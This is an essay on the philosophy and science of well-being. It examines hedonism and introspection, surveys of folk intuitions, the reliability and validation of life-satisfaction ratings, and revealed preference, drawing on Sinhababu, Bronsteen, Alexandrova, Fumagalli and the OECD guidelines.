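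Lee offers a simpler defence in *Metaethical Experientialism*, using pain. He proposes pressing your hand to a hot skillet and asking whether anyone could know what that felt like without being in a position to know that it was bad. Someone might answer no and still insist that feeling bad is different from being bad. Lee agrees that the two phrases differ in meaning, but holds that an experience's feeling bad explains why it makes things worse. He also imagines a "hedonic invert", whose burns hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from how they feel that they are good. This person seems much more confused than someone who merely has strange moral opinions.

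I find that persuasive about pain. But it still relies on how the case seems to the reader, and Lee admits there may be nothing he can say to someone who finds the skillet example unconvincing. The judgement is at least easier to check than a hunch about how good someone else's friendship is, because anyone can compare it with their own experience of pain.

Lee's defence doesn't lead to hedonism either. He points out that someone could accept it and still believe in an objective list of pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Even if we learn the value of pleasure and pain by feeling them, it doesn't follow that nothing else has value.

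### How far introspection can be trusted

Even if we could introspect goodness, we might do it badly. In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon argues against Sinhababu that introspection is too unreliable to show that suffering is bad. He draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that people confuse mild pains with itches and that a football player may sincerely deny being hurt. He also cites evidence that people confabulate, sincerely reporting thoughts or motives they did not have. Culture also affects how people interpret sensations. For example, people in some societies learn to experience the burn of chilli peppers as pleasure.

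Sinhababu replies that people also misperceive things when they see them in poor conditions, yet nobody gives up on vision. He notes that even Schwitzgebel concedes that people can tell when they are in serious pain. This seems enough to answer the examples. Confusing a slight pain with an itch gives no reason to doubt that a burn hurts, and much of the research on confabulation concerns why people did something, not how something feels. The chilli-eater needn't be mistaken either, as the burn may have become pleasant.

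Delon has a better objection, which is that judging pain to be bad is not itself a sensation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people have introspective access to their sensations, but have to interpret their own judgements and decisions much as they interpret other people's. If he is right, someone could know exactly how a burn feels, while her verdict on its value came from upbringing or habit. Delon takes from Nietzsche the further idea that suffering can have value as part of a story of achievement, in which case its value would depend on the rest of the person's life. (A hedonist will reply that the suffering is still bad in itself, however good the whole story is.)

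Sinhababu has to explain why some people think their pleasures are bad. His example is someone who feels guilty about sex and concludes that the pleasure of it is bad too. He thinks we can discard this belief because it came from guilt rather than introspection. But on his own account of moral belief, pleasant feelings such as delight lead people to believe that things are good. Perhaps delight is also why someone enjoying a cake believes that her pleasure is good. If so, the belief he wants to keep comes from the same unreliable process as the guilty person's belief. To rule this out, he needs a way to tell which beliefs come from introspection without already assuming that pleasure is good.

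Sinhababu's reply to evolutionary objections has a similar problem. Animals that minded being injured were more likely to survive, and Delon reports the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that we would therefore believe pain is bad whether or not it is. Sinhababu answers that natural selection favoured the ability to know our own experiences accurately, and that our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this ability. His answer works only if goodness is one of the features we can detect with this ability, which the nihilist disputes.

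### Does disagreement count against hedonism too?

Most philosophers aren't hedonists. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues cite a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 13% of professional philosophers accepted hedonism about well-being, 19% accepted a preference theory and 53% accepted an objective list. Respondents could choose more than one. If disagreement is a reason to doubt a belief, it might seem to be a reason to doubt hedonism too.

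People who reject hedonism usually accept that pleasure is good, and Hooker, for example, includes it on his objective list. They deny that it is the *only* good, so their rejection of hedonism isn't a reason to doubt that pleasure is good. Sinhababu expects this resistance to hedonism and attributes it to the intuitions whose reliability he has already challenged. He compares it to an optical illusion, which looks the same even to someone who knows it is one, and thinks hedonism will feel wrong even to hedonists.

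This answers the objection for intuitions about cases, but Sinhababu's own premises are controversial. The claim that someone must be wrong in every moral disagreement assumes that moral truths are objective. He acknowledges that some philosophers reject this, says he can't do their views justice, and assumes they are mistaken. The claims that goodness is identical to pleasure and that feelings represent by resemblance are just as disputed. If widespread disagreement shows that a method is unreliable, philosophical argument looks unreliable too, including the argument for hedonism. He replies that people disagree less about how to form beliefs than about morality. That is plausible for simple rules, such as not believing something just because one wishes it were true, but much less so for the theories he needs to show that pleasure is an exception.

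### Doubting other goods without rejecting them

In the original paper, Sinhababu concludes only that we should doubt that anything other than pleasure is good, which is weaker than the ordinary hedonist claim that nothing else is good. The 2023 essay goes further and concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing", because there is insufficient evidence for any others.

This last step needs a further assumption. Introspection can only inform us about experiences, so it would not reveal the goodness of friendship even if friendship were good. Sinhababu considers whether some other reliable process might exist, and answers that finding one would be a breakthrough, since nobody has yet produced evidence of one. That may justify suspending judgement about whether friendship is good, but it doesn't make it improbable. He also appeals to simplicity, since a theory with one good is simpler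 than a theory with five, but philosophers disagree about how much simplicity should count here.

Doubting that friendship and achievement are good can lead to a different welfare ranking than denying it. Mara scores 8 for pleasure, 3 for friendship and 2 for achievement, while Tomas scores 5, 8 and 7. Suppose pleasure certainly counts, and there is a probability *p* that friendship and achievement both count as much as pleasure, point for point, and otherwise neither counts at all. Mara's expected total is 8 + 5*p* and Tomas's is 5 + 15*p*, so Tomas is ahead if *p* is more than 0.3. Someone could therefore think pleasure is probably the only good and still expect Tomas to be better off. A measure that leaves out friendship and achievement treats *p* as zero, which amounts to denying that they count.

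A thorough sceptic could reply that, without reliable intuitions, friendship is as likely to be bad in itself for Tomas as good, so the two possibilities cancel, which would justify leaving friendship out. But this assumes that we have no more reason to think friendship good for people than bad for them, and people's disagreements about slavery and revenge are weak evidence for such a strong claim.

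### Easier to measure does not mean more important

Sinhababu's argument can easily be confused with the much simpler argument that welfare measures should count only feelings, because feelings are easier to measure than achievement or friendship.

Sinhababu is trying to show how we know that pleasure is good, which bears on what a measure of welfare should count. How easily researchers can measure pleasure affects only whether they can tell how much of it someone has. He could be right even if nobody could measure another person's pleasure. Mara would then know that her pleasure was good, though a researcher would have no idea how much of it she had. Even a perfect pleasure meter would not show that pleasure was worth having.

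The premise of the simpler argument is also doubtful, since Tomas's evenings with friends are easier to count than his feelings are to measure. Height is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it part of welfare. Ease of measurement is a good reason to start with feelings, or to use them as evidence about other things, but not a reason to set the value of those other things at zero.

Economists have made this kind of mistake, but in favour of preferences. Bronsteen and colleagues summarise a history by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which economists at first used preferences only as a stand-in for happiness, which they still thought was what mattered. During the twentieth century they gradually forgot this reasoning and came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare itself.

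### Asking many people instead of one philosopher

If the trouble with intuition is that it is private, one remedy is to survey many people. Anyone can repeat the survey, so the answers can at least be checked in public. Robert Nozick's experience machine is an obvious subject for such a survey because philosophers have relied heavily on the reaction it provokes. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter it.

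Some people may refuse to enter the machine because they think a life of illusion is worse for the person who lives it. Others may worry about leaving their families, doubt that the machine would work, or simply prefer the life they know. We could test for that last motive by asking people to imagine learning that their lives so far have taken place inside a machine, and that they may now leave for an unfamiliar real life. Someone who would refuse both to enter and to leave probably cares more about keeping her present life than about reality. Even someone who does care about reality needn't accept an objective list. As van der Deijl explains, a preference theorist can say that the machine frustrates her desire for real experiences.

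Researchers still disagree about Nozick's argument despite the experiments. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* was written by four philosophers and lawyers. Brian Leiter accepts the argument, John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur reject it, and Kevin Tobia is ambivalent because of experimental work by De Brigard, Weijers, and Hindriks and Douven.

Some other experiments ask people to judge a life someone else is already living, instead of asking what they would choose. Bronsteen and colleagues describe a series by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron (2019). In one story, a man is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated how his life was going before and after they learned of the deception. Their ratings depended mainly on his state of mind, although his real circumstances mattered more when the question was about a "good life" or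 "doing well" than when it was about being "happy". Further stories combined good or bad feelings with good or bad circumstances. The circumstances had a "sizeable" effect on the ratings, but a much smaller one than the feelings did.

Kneer and Haybron did not test preferences, so Bronsteen and colleagues ran two experiments that included all three theories. In the first, 1,253 people recruited online each read one short story about Richard, a painter, investor or soccer player. The researchers varied his happiness, his professional success or how far he had the career he wanted, and tried to hold the other two constant. Participants then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

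| What the researchers varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Professional success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Having the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three made a difference, which counts against the view that only one of them matters to ordinary people. Happiness made the largest difference, but mainly at the bottom of the scale. Moving Richard from sad to neutral raised his rating by 1.9 points. Moving him from neutral to happy raised it by only 0.9, about the same as the rise from having no strong career preference to having the career he always wanted. So these participants seem to have thought that misery is especially bad for a person, but they could still have thought that happiness is only one good among several once he is no longer miserable.

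The sad version of the painter's story also changes more than his mood. Richard is unhappy because he feels he has never lived up to his promise. Participants may have rated him lower for failing by his own standards as well as for being sad, and a preference theorist would do the same.

In the second experiment, 1,128 people read stories in which happiness conflicted with success or with getting what one wanted. In one story, Jenny is happy teaching ballet in a small town, though she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris but is miserable. Across the stories, characters who were happy but hadn't got what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, compared with 3.71 for those who had got what they wanted but were unhappy. Characters who were happy but unsuccessful averaged 5.02, compared with 3.89 for those who were successful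 but unhappy.

Happiness won clearly, but the comparison may not have been fair. Bronsteen and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure happy Jenny is as happy as famous Jenny is successful. The stories also tested objective list theory only through professional success. Happy Jenny goes bowling with her friends at weekends, while famous Jenny goes to parties where she feels pressure to impress celebrity acquaintances. Someone whose objective list includes friendship could easily prefer happy Jenny's life.

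To deal with the first of these problems, the researchers took participants' own ratings of how happy, satisfied and successful each person was, and estimated how strongly each rating predicted the judgement of well-being with the other two held constant. They standardised the estimates so that the three could be compared. For the stories about happiness and success, the estimates were 0.57 for happiness, 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.20 for success. For the stories about happiness and preferences, they were 0.66, 0.09 and 0.18 respectively. Bronsteen and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that ordinary people think happiness matters most.

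But when ordinary people say "happy", they may not mean what a hedonist means by "pleasure". The same paper cites several studies in which participants called someone less happy if he was morally bad. If calling someone happy is partly a judgement about how he lives, a strong link between happiness and well-being supports hedonism less than it seems to.

### What agreement is evidence of

If better experiments confirmed all this, we would learn a good deal about the *concept* of welfare that people use. If nearly everyone thought that a successful but miserable person was doing badly, a researcher who used "well-being" to mean only success would be using the word misleadingly. It is less clear whether agreement also shows what is actually good for people.

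When more people are asked, their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but a bias they all share remains. If the curved glass of a jar makes it look bigger to everyone guessing how many beans it holds, the average will be wrong however many people guess. Similarly, a survey can show that a philosopher's intuition is unusual, but it can't show that a common intuition is correct, because everyone may share the same bias. Sinhababu makes this point about elderly parents.

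Bronsteen and colleagues treat people's judgements as data that a theory of welfare should take into account, though they do not claim that a survey can decide what welfare is. Their reason is that many philosophers hold that what is good for a person must be something she does or can care about. If nobody cared about something that was supposedly good for them, it is hard to see why it should matter to them. On that view, what people care about is evidence about welfare. A defender of an objective list can reject this because people may fail to care about what is good for them, but she then has to explain how she knows what is good for them.

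The philosophers' preference for objective lists doesn't settle the question either. They may have thought harder about the cases, or they may be unusual people whose training has changed their intuitions. Bronsteen and colleagues leave both explanations open.

Hedonists who appeal to the survey results face a further difficulty. If ordinary judgements are good evidence, they support counting success and preferences as well as happiness. If they are as unreliable as Sinhababu believes, hedonists can ignore what they imply about success and preferences, but can't then use them to support the importance of happiness.

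## Asking people to rate their whole lives, and testing whether the ratings are valid

Researchers can ask each person how well her own life is going, rather than what makes lives go well in general. Most rich countries now follow guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that sets standards for official statistics. The question in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a whole number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Tomas answers 8 and Mara answers 6, so Tomas now ranks higher, although Mara's day was more pleasant.

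### One question, or five

Psychologists often use a longer questionnaire, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate how far they agree with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, the statements are:

1. My life is close to my ideal.
2. The conditions of my life are excellent.
3. I am satisfied with my life.
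4. I have so far got the important things I want.
5. If I lived my life again, I would change almost nothing.

The score is the sum, which can run from 5 to 35. If Tomas answers 6, 5, 6, 6 and 4, he scores 27. The main advantage over a single question is that careless answers do less damage. A two-point slip on one statement moves his score by 2 points out of a range of 30, while the same slip on the single question moves it by a fifth of the whole range. Single questions survive because they are convenient and seem to capture the overall rating efficiently, according to *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*

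The longer scale also doesn't let respondents choose how much each consideration counts. Someone who is content now but wishes she had spent her twenties differently will agree with the third statement and disagree with the fifth. Diener's scoring counts the two answers equally, whereas with the single question she decides how much her regrets matter.

Apart from that, both versions seem to have two virtues that are hard to combine. The respondent may count anything she cares about, so she does the selecting and weighting that cause so much trouble for an objective list. Tomas can include his friends, his bridge and his bad back, in whatever proportions he likes. Yet the result is one recorded number, so a hedonist and a believer in objective lists will both write down 8, and anyone with the data can check their averages. The question is also quick, since the OECD allows about a minute for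 it and two others.

Someone still has to decide that a person's own judgment of their life is the right thing to measure. The rating also doesn't show how the person reached it. If Tomas's rating falls to 6 next year, a reader of the data can't tell whether he lost a friend or started to care more about money.

### What a verdict can leave out

A person who sums up her life in a few seconds may forget something that matters to her. Researchers can prompt her by asking about particular areas of life, but then they are again the ones choosing which areas to include. The OECD, for example, has a set of ten such questions, on areas such as health, relationships and safety.

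She may also be wrong about her life. Hooker's amateur sleuth, who died falsely believing she had solved her case, would have rated her life highly for a success she never had. Sumner therefore holds that satisfaction counts only if the person is well informed and nobody has manipulated her into it. This requirement makes the theory more plausible but much harder to apply, since no survey can show what Tomas would answer if he knew everything his friends said about him. The problem is smaller when comparing large groups, if serious deception is rare or about equally common in each.

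Haybron also thinks most people have no settled way of adding up the very different good and bad things in their lives, so any total is partly arbitrary. He also points out that "satisfied" can mean "good enough". Tomas might answer 8 because he has no complaints, while Mara answers 6 because she expects a great deal, even if both think Mara's life is better.

The first doubt seems overstated. People can judge that one film was better than another without a formula for weighing acting against plot. And if their judgements of their lives were mostly arbitrary, their answers would vary much more from one survey to the next than they do. The second doubt is harder to dismiss. Gallup uses a different question, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life for them. People are then less likely to report only whether their lives are acceptable, but they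 still have to imagine the best possible life.

This becomes a serious problem when hardship has limited what someone can imagine. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (Fumagalli, 2022) discusses people who have adjusted to oppression and no longer think freedom would improve their lives. A woman who has learned never to expect schooling, or any say in her household, may answer 8 as sincerely as Tomas does.

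Defenders can reply that people who adjust to hardship have not always lowered their standards. If someone who can no longer run joins a choir and comes to love it just as much, her rating may recover because her life has improved. It could also recover because she has stopped hoping for more. A question about the past can help to distinguish the two, and the OECD's longer set of questions asks people how satisfied they were a year ago. Suppose a man rates his life 4 just after an accident and 7 a year later. If he still rates the earlier time 4, he is probably applying the same standard and his life has improved. If he now rates it 7, his standard may have changed, or he may have forgotten how bad things were.

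None of this helps with the woman who never expected anything else, because she has no earlier standard to compare with her current one. Someone else would have to judge that she expects too little, and much of the appeal of asking her was avoiding that kind of judgement.

Critics have a more basic objection to the view that welfare *consists in* a favourable verdict on one's life. On that view, Mara could make her life go perfectly by resolving to call it a 10, and a dog, which presumably has no opinion of its life as a whole, would have no welfare to damage. These are good reasons to reject the view, but they don't show that surveys fail to measure welfare. A doctor asks patients how they feel without supposing that health consists in their answers. Similarly, if ratings are evidence of welfare rather than welfare itself, we need to ask how good that evidence is.

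### Do people give the same answer twice?

Researchers usually test whether a measure is valid by *construct validation*, which checks whether its scores relate to other measures as the theory of the thing measured predicts. But the measure first has to give consistent scores. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, distinguish a measure's *reliability*, how consistent its scores are when researchers repeat it under similar conditions, from its *validity*, whether the scores come from the thing it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

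When Diener and his colleagues gave their scale to the same students two months apart, the scores had a correlation of 0.82. Over periods of 5 to 12 years, the correlation between life satisfaction ratings falls to about 0.5. Some of that fall is a good sign, because a valid measure should change when people marry, fall ill or lose their jobs. In 2007, the psychologists Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan estimated that about 30% of the variation in ratings comes neither from stable differences between people nor from lasting changes in their lives.

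That is a lot of noise in a single answer. Suppose the ratings in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points. If 30% of the variance is temporary, the temporary part has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Two people who are equally satisfied with their lives in the long run would then give ratings that differ by 2 points or more about one time in five. So Tomas's lead over Mara could easily be due to the day the interviewer called. In an average over 2,000 people, though, the same noise typically moves the result by only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

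Averaging works only if the errors are unrelated, and some famous experiments suggested that trivial circumstances push everyone's answers the same way. People reported greater satisfaction with their lives if they had just found a dime. They also did so when a disabled person was in the room, apparently because they compared themselves with that person. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, and they interviewed 84 people by telephone on sunny or rainy days. People in better moods gave higher ratings, but if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, ratings were no longer lower on rainy days. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people often judge their lives by their current mood, but discount it when they notice what caused it.

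Lange and Grünbaum report that Hausman cites the findings about the coin and the disabled person as a reason to doubt the Satisfaction With Life Scale. If ten cents can noticeably improve someone's opinion of her whole life, she probably didn't have much of an opinion before.

The effects have not held up well. Psychologists later repeated the mood experiments in nine studies with between 118 and 401 participants each, about 2,000 in all. Most found no statistically significant effect, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than the original ones. Lange and Grünbaum also cite a review by Lucas, Shigehiro Oishi and Diener, which indicates that most effects of context are small or absent. The small samples in the early work probably explain part of the difference. With 30 people in each of two groups, a difference must exceed about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant.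 If the true effect is smaller than that, experimenters will get a significant result only when chance has exaggerated it. (The nine studies dealt with mood, so they are weaker evidence against the experiment with the disabled person, which turned on comparison.)

A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Willroth, John and colleagues propose in *Understanding short-term variability in life satisfaction* that people differ in how they evaluate their lives, which might explain why daily ups and downs affect some people's ratings more than others'. Two large Canadian health surveys fit this idea, since the weather had more influence on the answers of women and of people in poor health.

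The context of a survey can also change people's ratings by a fairly large amount. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives markedly lower when Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics. People tend to give higher ratings over the telephone than in person.

### What the OECD recommends

The OECD's current guidelines, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), deal with these effects mainly by keeping survey conditions the same. They advise statistical offices to ask about life satisfaction near the start of a survey, after neutral questions such as age, and never straight after questions about income, unemployment, discrimination or political beliefs. Offices should use the exact wording and the 0-to-10 scale, with words only at the two ends, because phrases like "somewhat satisfied" are hard to match across languages. The guidelines also advise surveying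 at least 2,000 people, preferably 5,000, at least once a year, and reporting whether people answered in person, by telephone or online. Nobody may answer for someone else in the household.

These rules can't establish what Tomas would have answered under ideal conditions, if such conditions exist. But if every survey starts the same way, the questionnaire is less likely to be the cause of a fall in the national average.

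The OECD recommends asking about life satisfaction if a survey has room for only one question about how people experience their lives. Its core set of questions adds one about how worthwhile people find the things they do and one about pain over the past week. It advises publishing the average rating together with the share of people who answer 4 or lower, since the average can rise without any improvement among the least satisfied. By 2023, nearly 90% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction ratings in national surveys. The OECD's wider framework treats people's evaluations and feelings as only one component of well-being, alongside others such as health, income, knowledge and social connections, so the OECD doesn't use the rating as a measure of total welfare.

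### Checking the ratings against other evidence

If ratings measure how satisfied people are with their lives, they should agree with other measures of the same thing. One check is to ask someone who knows the person well to rate that person's satisfaction. In 2009, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples in which researchers had done this for life satisfaction and other aspects of well-being. The average correlation between people's own ratings and those of their friends or relatives was 0.42.

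Measurement error lowers that correlation, because two noisy measures can't correlate perfectly even if they measure exactly the same thing. In the standard model, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If people's own ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and their friends' ratings only 0.5, then √(0.8 × 0.5) is about 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.42 implies a true one of about 0.66. But Tomas's friends may think he is satisfied because he tells them so, in which case their ratings aren't independent evidence that his own is valid.

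In 2010, Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu tested the ratings without relying on anyone's impression of anyone else. They used a health survey in which 1.3 million Americans rated their satisfaction with life, and adjusted each state's average for its residents' incomes and other characteristics. They then compared the results with an existing ranking of the quality of life in each state. Economists had compiled the ranking from facts such as sunshine, crime, air quality and commuting time, and had inferred the value of each from wages and house prices. They reasoned that if people accept lower pay or more expensive housing to live somewhere sunny, the sunshine must be worth at least that much to them. The two measures had a correlation of 0.6 across the states.

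This is strong evidence that the answers contain information about people's circumstances. The comparison uses state averages, so it is much weaker evidence that any one answer is accurate. The economic ranking is based on what people are willing to pay for, so the result shows agreement between two methods that both rely on people's own judgments. A hedonist who distrusts both methods could accept the correlation and still doubt that either measures welfare.

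Ratings also predict what people do. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Oswald examined surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, some for decades. The lower people's ratings were, the more likely they were to later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, or to go to hospital. A person's single rating predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about them. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a fall from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving by about as much as a fall from 4 to 3.

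We can conclude that people treat the steps on the scale as equal, making it an interval scale, only if the chance of leaving itself rises evenly with dissatisfaction, and the data can't show that separately. Much of this evidence also concerns only one part of life. The OECD notes that dissatisfaction with a job predicts resignation and dissatisfaction with a marriage predicts divorce. These results aren't surprising, and they don't show that people can combine their satisfaction with each into one accurate total. The evidence for whole-life ratings is less direct, although Oparina and Srisuma (2019), in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, cite research in which whole-life ratings also predicted resignations, divorce and suicide.

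A good measure should also diverge from measures of other things. If life satisfaction ratings closely tracked people's eagerness to please the interviewer, researchers would suspect that the ratings were measuring that eagerness instead. In 2005, Marne Arthaud-Day and colleagues examined whether questionnaires about good feelings, bad feelings and satisfaction with life measure one thing or three, and concluded that the correlations supported three. So the data can be correct even when Mara has the better day and Tomas the higher rating, because they may be doing well in different respects.

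It isn't always obvious what a measure of welfare should be uncorrelated with. Lange and Grünbaum suggest that welfare should be unrelated to intelligence, but then point out that some kinds of intelligence may well contribute to it. A correlation could therefore mean that the questionnaire is faulty or that clever people's lives go slightly better. The researcher needs some theory of welfare to decide which.

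Oparina and Srisuma tried to estimate the errors in the ratings directly, using a survey of 35,000 British households. They treated a reported rating as the person's true satisfaction plus an error. Nobody can observe true satisfaction, so they used two other measures, one of mental health and one of neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). They assumed that these two measures are related only through true satisfaction. Under that assumption, if reports contained no errors, the measures would be unrelated among people who gave the same rating. They were still related, both in the whole sample and in 26 of 32 social groups.

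Correcting for the errors made little difference to the main results. For example, health and marriage still went with greater satisfaction. But the corrected estimates suggest that women overstate their satisfaction relative to men, which could help explain why women report being more satisfied even though they are often worse off in income and employment. The method's weak point is its assumption about the two other measures, which Oparina and Srisuma acknowledge they can't test. Anxious people may well score badly on a mental health questionnaire however satisfied they are with their lives, and the method would count that as an error in the ratings.

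### What agreement shows

Together, this evidence makes it very hard to believe that the ratings are meaningless. Several of the checks are independent of each other, so their agreement gives us some reason to trust the results, just as we have some reason to trust eyewitnesses who give the same account of an accident without having spoken to each other. Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence also shows that the ratings measure *welfare*.

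Alexandrova thinks that validation, done properly, can answer sceptics who doubt that welfare is measurable. As Lange and Grünbaum reconstruct her argument, researchers start with a theory of what welfare is for some group of people and write questions to match it. The theory predicts what the answers should and shouldn't correlate with. When a prediction fails, the researchers have to change the questions, change the theory or find fault with the data. If a questionnaire and its theory survive many rounds of this, we have good reason to trust both. (She is defending the procedure as it should be. With Haybron, she has criticised the way psychologists actually carry it out.)

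Part of the attraction is that researchers don't have to settle the philosophical debate first. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, argues that sciences have often made progress by leaving such debates unresolved.

Lange and Grünbaum reply that the argument works only if data are allowed to change the theory of welfare. If no result could count against the theory, passing the test doesn't support it. They imagine one theory on which university students do well by developing their talents and capacity for reflection, and another on which they do well by having more good feelings than bad. Suppose the first theory predicts that the students who have developed themselves most will spend more time with friends, but they spend less. Suppose also that scores for feelings fit better with life satisfaction, income and social life. By the usual logic of validation,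 the second theory then looks like the better account of students' welfare.

Many moral philosophers would reject that conclusion, because they think careful reflection on possible lives is the only way to find out what is good for people. When Hooker imagines two lives that differ only in achievement, it doesn't matter whether any such pair of people exists. On this view, correlations can show how best to measure welfare once we know what it is, but they can't show what it is. So a sceptic of this kind won't be convinced by validation unless she first gives up her method.

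Alexandrova's distinction between levels of theory offers a possible solution. On this view, survey data could not revise general theories such as hedonism, but could revise narrower ones, such as an account of what is good for children or for cancer patients. Lange and Grünbaum answer that someone who believes hedonism is true of everyone will think it true of cancer patients too, whatever correlations the surveys find. They conclude that those who let data revise theories of welfare seem to neglect that welfare is a matter of value, while those who refuse lose their best reply to the sceptic.

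Their argument is convincing about what welfare is, but much of the evidence for life satisfaction ratings addresses a more modest psychological question, such as whether 8 fairly records Tomas's opinion of his life. Even the most traditional philosopher can let data answer that question, and the repeated tests, the friends' reports and the later divorces all bear on it. Data can also matter to a philosophical theory that takes some fact for granted. If ratings really had jumped whenever someone found a coin, most people would have had no settled opinion of their lives, and a theory of welfare as life satisfaction would have had little to describe.

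The example of the students also shows why correlations alone can't identify what is good for people. The scores for feelings did well partly because they correlated with life satisfaction and income. Someone who thinks that developing one's talents is what matters has little reason to expect her measure to correlate with those, so choosing them as the tests already favours measures of feelings. Wealth would also pass many such tests, though it is only a means to welfare.

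### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Defenders of validation often point out that scientists built good thermometers long before they understood heat. The philosopher Hasok Chang has written a history of how they did it. Early instrument makers knew little more than that air and liquids usually expand when they feel hotter. That let them rank things from cold to hot. But to check whether mercury expands by the same amount for every degree, they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be accurate.

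In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault got round this by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and others then gave temperature a theoretical definition, which scientists used to correct the instruments further. Chang calls this gradual process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use the best system they have while they look for ways to improve it.

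Psychologists do something similar when they compare questionnaires and discard the ones that give erratic results. The history of the thermometer is good evidence that measurement can start before philosophers agree on a definition, but much weaker evidence that we will eventually learn what welfare is by measuring it better.

Unlike psychologists studying welfare, physicists were largely free to let their instruments shape the concept of temperature. If psychologists decided to use "welfare" for whatever their questionnaires measured most consistently, people could still ask whether more of that was worth having. Fumagalli makes this point by calling welfare a "thick" concept, meaning that applying it both describes and evaluates someone's life. Temperature is not evaluative, so its history is not an example of measurement settling a question of value.

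Thermometers could also show that people's impressions were mistaken. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. People came to trust the thermometer over their skin partly because it was better at predicting when things would freeze or melt. Suppose a survey finds that the woman who never expected schooling is doing as well as Tomas, and a critic disagrees. Her rating may correctly predict that she won't leave her husband or her village, but the critic never denied that. No comparable prediction would show whether the survey's finding or the critic is right about how well her life is going.

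Regnault could also put two thermometers in the same bath of oil to compare them, but no researcher can have Tomas and Mara live the same life to see whether they give it the same rating.

### Theory first, or theory and data together

Fumagalli describes van der Deijl as one of those who think philosophers should first work out what welfare is, and scientists should then design measures to fit. But philosophers have been trying for more than two thousand years and still disagree. Some economists and psychologists prefer to start from the measurements, but these conflict too, and a government can't determine from the data whether to follow Mara's feelings or Tomas's rating.

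Alexandrova and others favour a *coherentist* approach, in which researchers revise theories and measurements in light of each other until they fit. Fumagalli objects that too many combinations fit. A psychologist can reach a consistent combination of life satisfaction theory and survey data, while an economist reaches an equally consistent one of preference theory and market data. The demand for coherence gives no reason to choose one over the other. Fumagalli also observes that coherentists turn to philosophical theory in hard cases, such as whether satisfying someone's immoral preferences makes that person better off.

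Under his own proposal, theory still determines what welfare is, regardless of what is easy to measure. But philosophers needn't agree on a complete theory before scientists can start, because the main theories already overlap on many particular goods. A hedonist values health because it makes life more pleasant, and a preference theorist values it because people want it, so both can support the same vaccination programme.

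This is a sensible way to handle things that count as good under every theory, and there are probably more of those than the philosophical debate suggests. It helps much less when a gain in one good means a loss in another, and Fumagalli concedes that disagreements about the goods' relative importance complicate such cases. A policy that moved people from lives like Mara's to lives like Tomas's would raise their average rating by two points and double their unpleasant hours each day. Even if both figures came from thoroughly validated questionnaires, the theories would still differ on whether the policy had done any good.

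## Reading preferences from choices

Economists have mostly preferred to watch what people do rather than use questionnaires, which rely on what people report about themselves. If preference theory is true and Tomas's written refusal of the easier job shows what he prefers, the refusal is public evidence about how well his life is going.

### From choices to a ranking

An economist who uses *revealed preference* records the options a person had at each choice and the one he took. Suppose that over several years Tomas chooses building bridges over a desk job, the desk job over teaching, and building bridges over teaching. These choices fit a single ranking, with bridges at the top and teaching at the bottom. The economist can then predict that Tomas would choose bridges if offered all three at once.

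Some sets of choices don't fit any ranking. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a consistency condition, which economists now call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Someone who takes A when B is available must never take B when A is available. If Tomas picks bridges over the desk job one year and the desk job over bridges the next, he breaks the condition, and his choices don't show which he prefers.

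The weak axiom isn't enough to guarantee a ranking if the economist sees only choices between pairs. Tomas could choose bridges over the desk job, the desk job over teaching, and teaching over bridges without ever reversing a choice. No ranking fits these choices, because each job would have to rank above itself. The economist can rule out such circles by adding a further condition, *transitivity*, or can offer Tomas all three jobs together. Whichever job he then takes, he passes over one he previously chose over it, which breaks the weak axiom.

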